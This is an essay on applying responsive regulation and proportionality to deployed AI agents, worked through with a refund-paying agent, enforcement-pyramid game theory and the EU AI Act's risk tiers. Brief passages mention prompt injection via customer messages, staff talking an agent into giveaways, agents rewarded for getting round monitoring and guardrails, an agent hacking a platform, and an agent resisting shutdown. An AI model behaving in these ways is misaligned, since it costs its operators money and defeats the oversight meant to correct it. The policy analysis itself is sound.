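# Responsive regulation and proportionate controls on deployed AI agents

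## AI agents, the firms that run them and the controls placed on them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as running software, sending messages or making payments, with little human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. Unlike a chatbot that gives a bad answer, an agent that makes a mistake may have already sent a payment before anyone can correct it. Regulators and companies therefore have to decide how strictly to control an agent, and when to tighten or loosen those controls.

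Responsive regulation is a theory of enforcement under which regulators begin with persuasion and adjust their severity to how the regulated firm behaves. Proportionality requires a control to suit its aim, go no further than needed and not impose burdens that outweigh its benefits. Lawyers and regulators developed both ideas for people and organisations, and neither fully fits software that acts on its own.

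### An agent that pays refunds

Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, states that there is no consensus definition and instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that agents work with only limited human oversight.

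A retailer might let an agent handle its refunds, with the ability to read customer accounts, send messages and pay money. The DRCF, the forum in which four UK regulators coordinate their work, gives a similar example in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) of a shop's assistant that starts refunds and issues vouchers within preset spending thresholds.

Suppose a customer writes that a 38-dollar kettle arrived cracked. The retailer's software passes the message to a language model, along with standing instructions, such as the returns policy, and a list of tools the model may call. The model produces a request to look up the order, and other software runs the lookup and returns the result. The model compares the date and price with the policy, then produces a request to pay 38 dollars, and the payment system makes the payment. Finally, the model drafts a message to the customer. The model only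 issues requests for the lookup and the payment, and other software carries them out. A check placed between the payment request and the payment works the same way whatever led the model to produce the request.

Such an agent can pay too much, pay the wrong person, or refuse a refund that the retailer owes. It can also disclose one customer's details to another, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a message (an attack known as prompt injection). In a 2025 trial, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with improved models and better oversight tools, did well in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a PlayStation 5. The sums were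 trivial and newer models may be harder to fool, but people persuaded the agent to give up money, and a dishonest customer would try the same on a refund agent.

### Who knows what, and who can change what

The refund agent involves four parties. The developer builds the model or agent. The operator, here the retailer, puts the agent into use and runs it. The user, here the customer, interacts with it, and the regulator enforces the law on the companies involved. These terms can confuse readers of the legal literature, because the European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer", while some scholars call the operator the "user".

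What these firms know about an agent is badly matched to their power over it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace this mismatch along the supply chain. A developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, and can retrain or withdraw it, but does not know how each customer will use it. The retailer knows its returns policy, its usual refund and its worst fraud. It writes the instructions, grants the permissions and decides when a member of staff must step in, but may not know about a weakness that the developer found months earlier. Often another company adapts the model for shops in general, so information passing between the developer and the retailer has to go through a third firm.

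The customer knows whether the kettle was cracked and whether the money arrived, and can complain. The customer can also lie.

A regulator usually knows less about any one agent than the other parties do, and it cannot itself switch off the retailer's system. It can change what the law demands of firms and the consequences of ignoring those demands, but several regulators share this power. In the DRCF's retail example, the data protection regulator may ask how the assistant handles personal data, and the financial regulator takes an interest if the assistant recommends store credit. The communications regulator may get involved if the assistant searches other shops' websites. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer protection body, is responsible for refunds.

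The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible when its AI agent gets a refund wrong, as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Reed and colleagues object that placing all liability on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. How far liability should extend back along the supply chain remains in dispute.

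### From published advice to losing the right to operate

An external control is one placed on an agent from outside, by law, its operator or its technical surroundings. Values that a developer trains into the model may be useful, but they are not external controls. For the refund agent, external controls range roughly as follows.

Published advice is the mildest control. The CMA advises businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review an agent's exchanges with customers, and to correct its prompts quickly if, for example, it keeps overlooking an extended returns policy. A reporting duty is slightly stricter and would require the retailer to tell a regulator when the agent pays the wrong accounts. The AI Act imposes a reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

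Under the AI Act, an operator of a "high-risk" system has binding duties to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent human oversight, maintain the quality of the input data, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend the system when risks emerge. These duties probably would not apply to a refund agent, since Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system, but ordinary consumer law already binds the retailer.

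The next step is a fine, which for breaches of UK consumer law can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The company may also have to compensate its customers.

Some controls require a person's approval while the agent is working. IMDA gives the example of an agent that runs on its own but must wait for a person before making a payment above a set amount. A blocked permission is stricter, because the payment system rejects any request over the limit, or the agent has no payment tool and can only read accounts. Shutdown stops the agent altogether. A retailer can shut the agent down itself, and a regulator can sometimes compel a shutdown, as Italy's data protection authority did in March 2023 when it temporarily prohibited OpenAI's ChatGPT service.

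The most severe sanction is withdrawal of the right to operate. A retailer doesn't need a licence to give refunds, but if its agent also arranged credit or insurance, it might need authorisation from the financial regulator. A firm that loses its authorisation loses that line of business as well as the agent.

### Pressure on a firm and limits on an agent

The controls belong to two separate scales, though they are often treated as one. Advice, reporting duties, binding duties, fines and loss of a licence put pressure on the firm that runs an agent. Approval steps, blocked permissions and shutdown limit the agent itself.

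Pressure works when people anticipate a penalty and want to avoid it, as when the retailer's managers spend money to avoid a fine. It is doubtful that AI agents can be deterred this way, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives several reasons. Agents do not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so the usual penalties give them no reason to comply. A developer could build in some self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with the people it serves, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Kolt's other point seems more awkward for theories of deterrence: AI agents often do harm because they are not competent at the task, rather than from the bad motives that often lead human agents to do harm. The threat of a penalty would not stop an agent from misreading an order number, because the agent does not choose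 to misread it.

By contrast, Arbel and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that competent agents will respond to liability, asset seizure and other legal consequences, even without training on them, as long as the consequences help or hinder the agent's goals and the agent learns of them while it works. Their simulation lets readers watch language models adjust as the legal consequences change. The refund agent may well refuse less often if its goal includes saving the retailer money and someone tells it that wrongful refusals bring fines. But the same warning would not prevent errors caused by a misread order number or a fraudster's well-hidden instruction, so a regulator cannot count on legal threats to change an agent's behaviour.

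*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists sanctions that the law might impose on AI agents themselves, such as disabling them, deregistering them and confiscating their assets, and warns that designing such sanctions raises many difficulties. The paper treats these sanctions as incentives, but disabling an agent also works without any incentive effect. For example, a disabled agent can no longer issue refunds, whether or not the threat of being disabled influenced its behavior.

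A technical constraint is a limit built into an agent's surroundings. It is attractive because it is meant to hold whatever the agent chooses, but it may not always do so. Reed and colleagues warn that training may reward agents for finding ways around monitoring and guardrails, and they cite a July 2026 press report of an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform.

Controls can limit an agent's agency, which is what it is able to do, or its autonomy, which is how far it acts without a human's involvement. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) divides each into five levels. Payments are at the top level of agency, along with other actions that are hard to undo. If the refund agent could only prepare a pending refund for a clerk to release, its agency would drop one level. Requiring a clerk's approval before the agent itself pays would reduce its autonomy but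 not its agency. Safin and Balta argue that the two trade off, so an agent should be able to do less when humans have less chance to correct its errors. They offer this as a design principle and do not try to measure it.

A regulator can put more pressure on a firm without tightening the limits on its agent. If it fined the retailer heavily and the retailer paid but changed nothing, the agent would keep paying refunds as before. The retailer could also cut the agent's payment limit from 500 dollars to 50 overnight without the regulator's involvement. When a regulator orders a firm to limit its agent, the order puts pressure on the firm and the limit restricts the agent. This arrangement fails if the firm disobeys or the agent can get around the limit.

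### Testing a 50-dollar cap

Suppose a regulator proposes an order that the refund agent may pay no more than 50 dollars at a time and that larger refunds must go to a member of staff. The legal test of proportionality asks whether such a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. German courts developed the test to review the use of official power, and the EU's courts apply a version of it. It is more exacting than what companies often mean when they ask for "proportionate" regulation, which is little more than restraint. A retailer that sets its own cap does not have to justify it to a court in this way, but the same questions are still worth asking.

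A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim, so the regulator has to state the aim. If the aim is to prevent single large mistakes, the cap helps. If the aim is to limit total losses, the cap helps much less, because the agent could pay a 400-dollar refund in eight instalments or make a thousand wrong payments of 49 dollars. A limit on total daily payments would serve that aim better. The cap does not help customers whose valid refund requests the agent refuses.

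A control is necessary only if no milder measure would work as well. Instructing the agent never to pay more than 50 dollars is milder and cheaper, but IMDA cautions that an agent may bypass or "forget" such limits, and prefers system-level controls. A month-end audit is also milder, but it comes after the money has gone. The strongest alternative is a higher cap. If nearly all of the retailer's losses came from wrong payments above 200 dollars, a 200-dollar cap would protect it almost as well and interfere far less, and the regulator would have to explain why it chose 50.

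The last step weighs the cap's benefits against its costs. Part of this comparison can be calculated. Suppose a staff review costs 2 dollars, a wrong refund above the cap loses 150 dollars on average, and reviewers catch four errors in five. If *p* is the share of refunds above the cap that the agent gets wrong, each review saves an average of *p* × 0.8 × 150 dollars, or 120*p*. The reviews pay for themselves when 120*p* exceeds 2, which happens when the agent errs on more than one such refund in 60. If it errs less often, there is a case for raising the cap.

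Other drawbacks are harder to measure in money. A cap makes customers with larger claims wait longer for money they may have a statutory right to. It is easy to defend if a clerk answers those claims the same day, but if they sit in an unstaffed queue, the retailer could be in breach of the consumer law that the regulator enforces.

### Four views on how to scale control

People who accept all of this still disagree about where to start and what should trigger a change. Supporters of responsive regulation would begin by persuading the retailer, and would move up an enforcement pyramid only if the retailer failed to put things right. The pyramid ranks possible responses, with the mildest at the base. Supporters of risk tiers would set the retailer's duties before the agent paid any refunds, based on the harm that agents of its class could do. Those who put technical limits first would cap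 the agent's payments and permissions from the start, however good the retailer's record, because threats and duties do not stop a payment already under way. Those who favour guidance and existing law would hold the retailer to the consumer, data protection and financial rules that already bind it, explain how those rules apply to agents, and add new ones only where they prove inadequate.

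## The case for starting with persuasion and escalating

A regulator that learns that a retailer's agent has been refusing valid refunds can try to persuade the retailer to fix the problem, or it can punish the retailer. Regulators and academics argued for decades over which works. Some held that companies obey the law only when they face tough penalties, others that most will comply if officials explain and persuade. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) called this dispute barren and asked instead when to use each approach. Drawing on game theory and on fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, they concluded that a regulator should persuade first, punish a firm that takes advantage of this, and forgive it once it reforms.

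### Why persuasion comes first

Ayres and Braithwaite argue for starting with persuasion partly because prosecution is expensive. A mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also leads firms to look for loopholes, and the state then writes ever more specific rules to close them. They add that regulators have to rely on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. AI agents are changing that fast, although Ayres and Braithwaite wrote long before anyone sold them.

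The case for starting with persuasion also rests on firms' mixed motives. Braithwaite followed nursing home inspectors and reports that even where the authorities never prosecuted, profit-making homes often agreed to costly changes. Managers said they agreed because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Other homes cared only about profit, or maximised it once they had met a low minimum standard of care. The same manager could be conscientious in one meeting and calculating in the next, so an inspector who tries to sort firms into good and bad beforehand will often get it wrong.

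A regulator that tries persuasion on a cheat loses some time, but if it threatens a firm that was ready to comply, it may spoil the goodwill it needed. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who has honestly misread a rule. When the auditor treats him as a cheat, he stops trying to understand the law and sets out to beat the auditor. If the auditor had assumed good faith, the taxpayer would more likely have apologised and paid.

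Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to deal with, and ask the inspector to insist that it be fixed. The employee who reads the refund agent's logs is in a similar position, and is unlikely to volunteer anything to an official who starts by issuing a summons.

This fieldwork shows that mixed motives exist, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that it doesn't show how common each one is. They quote figures from Chester Bowles, based on his experience of American price controls in the Second World War. Bowles reckoned that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5 percent was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression of one wartime programme, but they help explain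 why Ayres and Braithwaite never recommend persuasion alone.

### The enforcement pyramid

In Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid, the regulator begins by persuading the firm. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence or temporarily shuts its plant, and finally revokes the licence. If the firm corrects the problem after the fine, the regulator moves back down towards persuasion. They draw the levels as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base and very few should reach the tip. The levels differ by industry.

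Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, argues that regulators should not decide in advance that serious matters belong near the top of the enforcement pyramid. He would start with dialogue even when a nuclear plant's operator flouts its safety obligations, unless there were compelling reasons not to. Critics reject this where a single failure could be catastrophic. He also matches each level of the pyramid to a kind of firm. Dialogue suits a firm that wants to comply, and penalties suit one that weighs fines against profits. But some firms fail because they lack competence, as when a plant manager doesn't have the engineering knowledge the job demands. Fining the manager won't supply that knowledge, so Braithwaite turns to what he calls incapacitation, in which the company has to move him out of the job or, if its whole management is no better, lose its licence.

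The severe levels exist largely to make the mild ones work. A manager who believes that the regulator can and will go further has a reason to settle early, and the regulator can remain polite. The middle levels matter as much as the top here. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air can almost never use it, because nobody would accept such a penalty for an ordinary breach, and the station knows this. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls an arrangement with a wide gap above the warnings a "broken pyramid", and thinks it may be worse than having no formal sanctions at all.

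Escalation also takes away the profit in stalling. A firm can save money by negotiating for months over a fixed penalty, but delay costs it money if the penalty grows in the meantime. Escalation can also make punishment cheap for the state. Near the base of the enforcement pyramid, a regulator can offer a firm the chance to compensate its victims and fund a new compliance system, and warn that refusal will bring a harsher response. If the firm accepts, it pays for its own punishment. Braithwaite sees this as an advantage for poor countries with few inspectors, and it would help any regulator dealing with thousands of small operators of AI agents.

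Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky surveyed 96 Australian regulators and found a cluster that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over banks but relied on quiet persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite called such agencies "benign big guns", but they admit that the survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals better than others did. An agency may rarely use its strongest powers because firms comply, or because those powers are too drastic to use.

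### A pyramid for the retailer

Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007 offers a model for the retailer with the refund agent. Scott presents it as a well-structured pyramid that rises from advice and warnings through compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payment notices to prosecution. Consumers can also sue for damages. If the agent has been rejecting valid claims for cracked goods, a pyramid for its operator might look like this, read from the bottom row up.

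| Level | What the regulator does | What leads it to go higher |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Bars the retailer from using any agent for refunds until it proves its competence | |
| Suspension | Orders the retailer to take the agent off refunds for a set period | The retailer restarts the agent with the same fault |
| Fine | Fines the retailer, and more heavily the longer it delays | The retailer pays and changes nothing |
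| Compliance notice | Orders a specific change, such as staff approval before the agent rejects a claim | The retailer ignores the notice |
| Undertaking | Accepts a signed promise to repay customers and report rejected claims each month | The retailer breaks its promise |
| Warning | Writes to the retailer and sets a date for the repair | The date passes without a repair |
| Persuasion | Shows the managers the complaints, asks what went wrong and agrees a repair | Managers do nothing and the rejections continue |

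Giving refunds doesn't require a licence, so removing the agent takes the place of revoking one. Whether a regulator can impose removal depends on the country. Suspension and removal limit the agent directly, while a fine only puts pressure on the firm.

Everything in the right-hand column describes the retailer's conduct, so another wrong rejection by the agent does not by itself justify escalation. The retailer may have repaired the first fault in good faith and then met a new one. The regulator has to find out whether the managers were unwilling or unable to fix the agent. If they were unable, Ayres and Braithwaite would have the regulator urge them to take expert advice before it imposed a fine. If the fault lies in the model, which only the developer can retrain, escalating against the retailer puts pressure on the wrong firm, and the regulator would need a separate pyramid for the developer.

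### The repeated game between regulator and firm

Braithwaite's account of persuasion relies on firms having some conscience. The political scientist Scholz gave nearly the same advice in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), but assumed that firms have none.

Scholz began with two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and an agency cooperated on production changes that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have. In another, the two sides fought in court, and the firm installed the smallest device the law allowed. For illustration, Scholz put the firm's yearly cost at 2 million dollars in the cooperative case and 3 million in the hostile one. He then added two hypothetical outcomes, in which a firm would spend only 1 million if it deceived a flexible agency, and 4 million if it cooperated but the agency insisted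 on the legal equipment as well.

The agency and the firm both do better by cooperating than by fighting, but the firm saves money this year by evading the rules, whatever the agency does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation is unlikely if the two meet only once. If they expect to meet again, the agency can play tit-for-tat, which means starting out lenient and then treating the firm according to what it did in the previous round.

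A simpler set of numbers shows when this works. They are invented, and give the firm's payoff in each round.

| | Lenient regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Firm evades | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Let *w* be the weight the firm puts on the next round relative to the present one. Scholz bases it on how heavily the firm discounts future money and how likely it thinks another round is. Against a tit-for-tat regulator, a firm that always complies earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, for a total of 3/(1 − *w*). A firm that always evades earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). A firm can also alternate, evading in one round, complying in the next under a strict regulator to be pardoned, and then evading again. It earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²).

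Complying is at least as good as constant evasion when *w* is at least (T − R)/(T − P), here 1/2, and at least as good as alternating when *w* is at least (T − R)/(R − S), here 2/3. Robert Axelrod, who studied such games with computer tournaments, found that if neither of these strategies beats compliance against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does, and Scholz relies on this result. So the firm complies if *w* is at least 2/3. At *w* = 0.9, compliance is worth 30, alternation about 26 and constant evasion 14. At *w* = 0.6, alternation is worth 7.8 and compliance 7.5.

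In Scholz's pollution example the threshold is 0.5, and he estimates that an average industrial company, with a cost of capital of about 20 percent, has a weight of about 0.8. That is well above the threshold, but it assumes that the firm and the agency are almost certain to meet again. A retailer that values next year's money at nine tenths of this year's, and sees a 70 percent chance of dealing with the regulator again, has a weight of only 0.63 and would cheat with the invented payoffs. An online seller that plans to close after Christmas has a weight near zero, so persuasion only gives it more time to cheat.

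### When the regulator misses some of the evasion

In Scholz's basic game, each side learns at the end of a round what the other did, but a consumer regulator usually won't know whether a firm complied. Suppose the regulator discovers evasion with probability *d* each round, and stays strict permanently once it does. From then on, the firm does best to keep evading, which earns it 1 each round, because complying with a strict regulator earns it 0.

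By evading once, the firm gains T − R, or 2, straight away. If the regulator finds out, the firm loses R − P, also 2, in every later round, and that stream of losses is worth *w*(R − P)/(1 − *w*) today. Compliance pays when *d* times this loss is at least as large as the gain, that is, when

*d* ≥ (1 − *w*)(T − R) / (*w*(R − P)).

At *w* = 0.9 this comes to about 11 percent. If a round is a year, a regulator would just reach that figure by inspecting each retailer at random about once every nine years, provided its inspections always caught evasion. If they caught only half of it, the regulator would have to inspect twice as often. At *w* = 0.8 the figure rises to 25 percent, and at *w* = 0.5 the regulator would have to catch every case.

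The low figure of 11 percent assumes that the regulator never forgives, which is the opposite of what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Under real tit-for-tat, a firm that gets caught is forgiven after a single round of compliance at a payoff of 0, so it loses 3 only once. To deter violations, the chance of detection then has to be at least (T − R)/(*w*(R − S)), or about 74 percent at *w* = 0.9. If the regulator stays strict for ten rounds and then starts afresh, about 17 percent is enough. A regulator that forgives quickly therefore needs much better information than one that stays strict for longer.

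An AI agent can err despite the retailer's best efforts, and from outside the firm the error can look like evasion. A regulator that never forgave would keep punishing a firm that had tried to comply. All of these figures describe a calculating firm with invented payoffs, and only evidence from actual enforcement can show how real firms respond.

### From one firm to a whole industry

Ayres and Braithwaite pair the pyramid of sanctions with a pyramid of regulatory strategies for a whole industry. At its base, the industry regulates itself. For example, retailers might agree through their trade association on a code for refund agents. If too many of them ignored the code, the government would move to enforced self-regulation. Each retailer would then write rules for its own agent, the regulator would publicly approve them, and a retailer that broke them could be punished by law. The next level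 is command regulation, under which the state writes the rules and officials decide case by case whether to punish. At the top, officials must punish every breach. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to an army that burns the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat.

The threat of stricter law gives honest firms a reason to restrain the others. Even if a large retailer with a careful agent may not mind how a careless competitor treats customers, it will mind if that conduct brings mandatory approval steps for the whole trade. Trade associations can pass on the warning and even exaggerate it. Enforced self-regulation looks promising for agents, since each retailer knows its own permissions and returns policy far better than a regulator does. But the regulator's staff would have to read every retailer's rules and recognise weak ones.

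Braithwaite and his colleagues later added a pyramid of supports. Regulators move up this pyramid by finding what firms do well and helping them extend it, so that leading firms raise the standard and the rest have to follow. A regulator might start by praising a retailer that lets customers reach a person whenever the agent rejects a claim. The regulator could then publish the method for others to copy, and later help pay to improve it.

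This is hard to reconcile with Braithwaite's argument in *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets. In most markets a firm has to compete for its reward, whereas a regulated firm is more likely to look for ways to game the system. If a regulator paid retailers for low error rates, some would presumably change what they counted as an error. Praise for a visible practice, such as a telephone line answered by a person, is harder to game.

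### A third party at the table

Cooperation and corruption both work best when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. In the Australian survey, regulators were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time, and recruited those inspectors from the industry. These conditions help trust grow, but they also help firms capture the regulator, meaning that it comes to serve their interests. Agencies often respond by rotating inspectors, which disrupts both trust and capture.

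Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, in which the law would give a public interest group three rights: to see all the information the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and to sue or prosecute if the regulator does not. Their simplest example is workplace safety, where an elected union representative accompanies the inspector and can pursue a case alone. For the refund agent, the third party could be a consumer organisation. It would see the complaints and the agent's records and join the first meeting with the managers.

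Their model of capture shows why they worry. The regulator's payoffs mirror the firm's: 5 for being strict with a firm that complies, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual hostility and 0 for being lenient with an evader. A captured regulator puts a weight *a*, between 0 and 1, on the firm's interests and the rest on its own. Leniency towards an evader, which brings the firm 5, is then worth 5*a* to the regulator, while strictness is still worth 1. The regulator therefore lets evasion pass once *a* exceeds one fifth.

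Ayres and Braithwaite were also surprised to find that some capture does good, because a regulator that cares about a firm will not harass it when it complies. But with these invented payoffs, that benefit appears only when *a* exceeds two fifths, and the regulator stops punishing evaders well before that. If a third party has the power to sue, winning over the regulator no longer protects the firm. The firm could try to win over the consumer organisation too. Ayres and Braithwaite's safeguard is that rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, are ready to replace one that has grown too close to the firm.

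*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects several objections to the proposal. Empowered groups may turn into shadow regulators, people will dispute whom these groups represent, and three-way talks may end in deadlock. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves accept that tripartism fails when the weaker party has no power base and no information. This would be a serious limit with AI agents, because a consumer organisation gains little from a right to see an agent's logs if it employs nobody who can interpret them.

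### Responding to more than the firm's compliance

Baldwin and Black, two legal scholars, take a wider view of what regulators should respond to. They drew on some fifty interviews at Britain's environment and food department in 2005, about work ranging from fisheries to fly-tipping. Regulators there had small budgets, unclear objectives and little idea of how many violations they were missing. A rule for responding to the violations an inspector happens to find is of limited help in those conditions.

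"Really Responsive Regulation" argues that a regulator should also respond to the firm's own culture and way of thinking (its "attitudinal setting"). Competitors may influence a retailer more than any regulator does. If every rival uses an agent to hold refunds down, a warning letter will do little to offset the pressure to match them.

The regulator's institutional environment also matters, including its budget, its legal powers and the other bodies in the field. Ayres and Braithwaite mostly picture one regulator dealing with one firm. Baldwin and Black found several bodies sharing responsibility for the same problem, and warn that firms may then not know which body to listen to. For example, a British retailer's AI agent that handles refunds can concern four regulators. If one is still persuading while another has begun to punish, the retailer does not face a clear escalation from persuasion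 to punishment.

A regulator that mixes advice with punishment may also confuse the firm, because advice is meant for firms willing to listen and punishment for reluctant ones. If an official asks the retailer for frank records to help it, and a colleague later uses those records to justify a fine, the retailer will be less frank next time.

Baldwin and Black also want regulators to respond to their own performance, including what their methods achieve and what they fail to detect. In fisheries, auditors thought it was impossible to tell how many violations went undetected, so the number of inspections was little guide to whether enforcement worked. Finally, regulators should respond to changes in any of these things. Such changes would be frequent with AI agents, because a retailer can replace the underlying model overnight and make last month's findings useless. Baldwin and Black recognise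 the worry that all this requires more analysis than regulators have the time and money to do. They list more things to notice than Ayres and Braithwaite do, but give a less definite rule for what to do next.

They also report an objection from the legal scholar Karen Yeung that bears on proportionality. On the pyramid, the severity of the response depends on whether the firm cooperates, so regulators can overlook how serious the harm is. A small shop that disputed a dozen wrong rejections might lose its agent, while a large retailer that cooperated over ten thousand of them stayed at the base of the pyramid. Scott would have regulators publish their enforcement policies and practices, which would help firms predict how officials will treat them but would not make the outcome in this example fair.

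Starting at the base of the pyramid fits the part of the legal test that requires a measure no harsher than the aim needs. The pyramid is harder to reconcile with the requirement to balance burden against harm. A regulator could reduce this conflict by waiting less time at each level when the harm is greater. The large retailer might get one week to repair its agent and the small shop three months.

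### Coming back down

Baldwin and Black doubt that a regulator can smoothly return to milder measures once a firm reforms, because severe sanctions can damage the relationship that mild ones depend on. A retailer that has just paid a large fine, for example, may send lawyers to the next meeting instead of the manager who understands the agent. Baldwin and Black add that the constant threat of severe sanctions can make compliance at the base of the enforcement pyramid involuntary.

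Ayres and Braithwaite answer the second point by arguing that people can feel trusted by someone who has power over them, as long as that person does not keep mentioning the power. An employee whose boss hands over 50 dollars to buy flowers for a sick colleague feels trusted. If the boss adds that misusing the money will mean dismissal, the feeling disappears. They would therefore keep punishment in the background until a firm's conduct calls for it.

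After escalating, the regulator has to decide when to relent. In the game with the invented payoffs, a firm at *w* = 0.9 would return to compliance if the regulator required up to ten rounds of good behaviour before relenting. At *w* = 2/3, it would do so only if the regulator required no more than two. A firm that expects a long future with the regulator can therefore tolerate slow forgiveness. But if a firm believes the regulator will never relent, it has no reason to return to compliance.

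In a later lecture, *The Essence of Responsive Regulation* (2011), Braithwaite treated flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid. A post from the IIRP, a graduate school for restorative practices, draws on the lecture to describe this kind of listening. Officials ask open questions and repeat back the commitments the other person has made. If that person resists, officials do not argue, but make clear that they will stay with the problem until it is solved. With the retailer, this might mean asking the managers why they think the agent rejects so many claims, and basing the fix on their answer.

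An official can listen at any level of the pyramid, even while imposing a fine, so some relationship may remain when it is time to move back down. The reply is weaker where the managers have stopped talking or simply think the rule is wrong. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that escalation works as intended only where regulators have the institutional capacity to align the law and people's moral views. If that is right, a retailer that sees nothing wrong with rejecting doubtful claims will see the fine as unjust and be harder to persuade afterward.

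## The case for fixing duties in advance by level of risk

A regulator can use an enforcement pyramid only after it learns that something has gone wrong. This may be tolerable with refunds, because a customer whose valid claim the agent rejects knows about it, can complain and can still get the money back. But suppose the retailer uses a similar agent to sort job applications, and the agent marks down everyone with a gap in their employment history. The applicants receive a polite rejection and cannot see how the agent treated anyone else, so few will complain. A regulator that waits for complaints may never get as far as persuasion, the pyramid's first step. Supporters of risk tiers therefore want duties to apply before the retailer starts using the agent.

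### Why act before anything goes wrong

The European Commission justifies the EU's AI Act partly by pointing to hidden harm. In its overview *AI Act*, the Commission explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. The Commission accepts that existing law gives some protection but considers it insufficient.

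Even when a harm comes to light, the remedy may come too late. A fine imposed after a job has been filled does not give the rejected applicant that job. Testing an agent before anyone uses it costs money, but it doesn't require someone to be harmed first and then notice and prove the harm. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, connects this reasoning with the precautionary principle, under which lawmakers should avoid an action that may do severe harm even while the science is uncertain. Teichmann finds the principle most clearly in the Act's outright bans.

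Fixed duties also help firms plan. Under responsive regulation, a firm's next obligations depend partly on how an official judges its conduct so far. With fixed duties, a developer can look up, before writing any code, what it will have to test and document. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk classification has the same effect in every EU member state, so a developer can prepare one set of documents for a hiring agent and sell the agent in both Lisbon and Helsinki.

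Fixing duties in advance also gives careful firms some protection from careless competitors. Suppose two developers sell hiring agents, and one spends 200,000 dollars a year on testing for bias. If the law requires testing only from firms that regulators have caught breaking the rules, the other developer can skip the tests and charge less until it is caught. Requiring both to test removes that advantage, as long as somebody checks that they comply. Fixing duties in advance also partly answers Yeung's objection to the enforcement pyramid, since a large firm cannot get lighter duties by cooperating with the inspector.

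The drawback of fixing duties in advance is that they also burden firms that would never have harmed anyone. Lawmakers can limit that burden by keeping the strictly regulated class small, as the AI Act tries to do.

### Four tiers, and separate rules for models

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, mostly by what people use them for.

| Tier | Examples | Effect of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Bans the practice |
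| High risk | Ranking job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams | Allows the system, with duties before and during use |
| Limited risk | Customer service chatbots, deepfakes | Requires disclosure that AI is involved |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Adds almost nothing |

The Act bans nine practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Most AI systems fall into the minimal tier, where developers and operators must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July 2026, softened this duty, and a firm need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

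An AI system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as some medical devices. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, policing and access to essential services. The Commission must review the list every year and can add to it under certain conditions.

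The Act classifies a system by the purpose its developer gives it in instructions, contracts and advertising, although Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's assumption of stable risks suits agents. The European Commission's draft guidelines would close some ways around this rule. A tool presented as good for almost anything would count as high-risk unless its developer consistently excluded high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material showed the tool ranking job candidates. Splitting the work among several agents would not avoid the rule, because agents that act together for a high-risk purpose would count as one system. Adding a human reviewer would not exempt a system either, since the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

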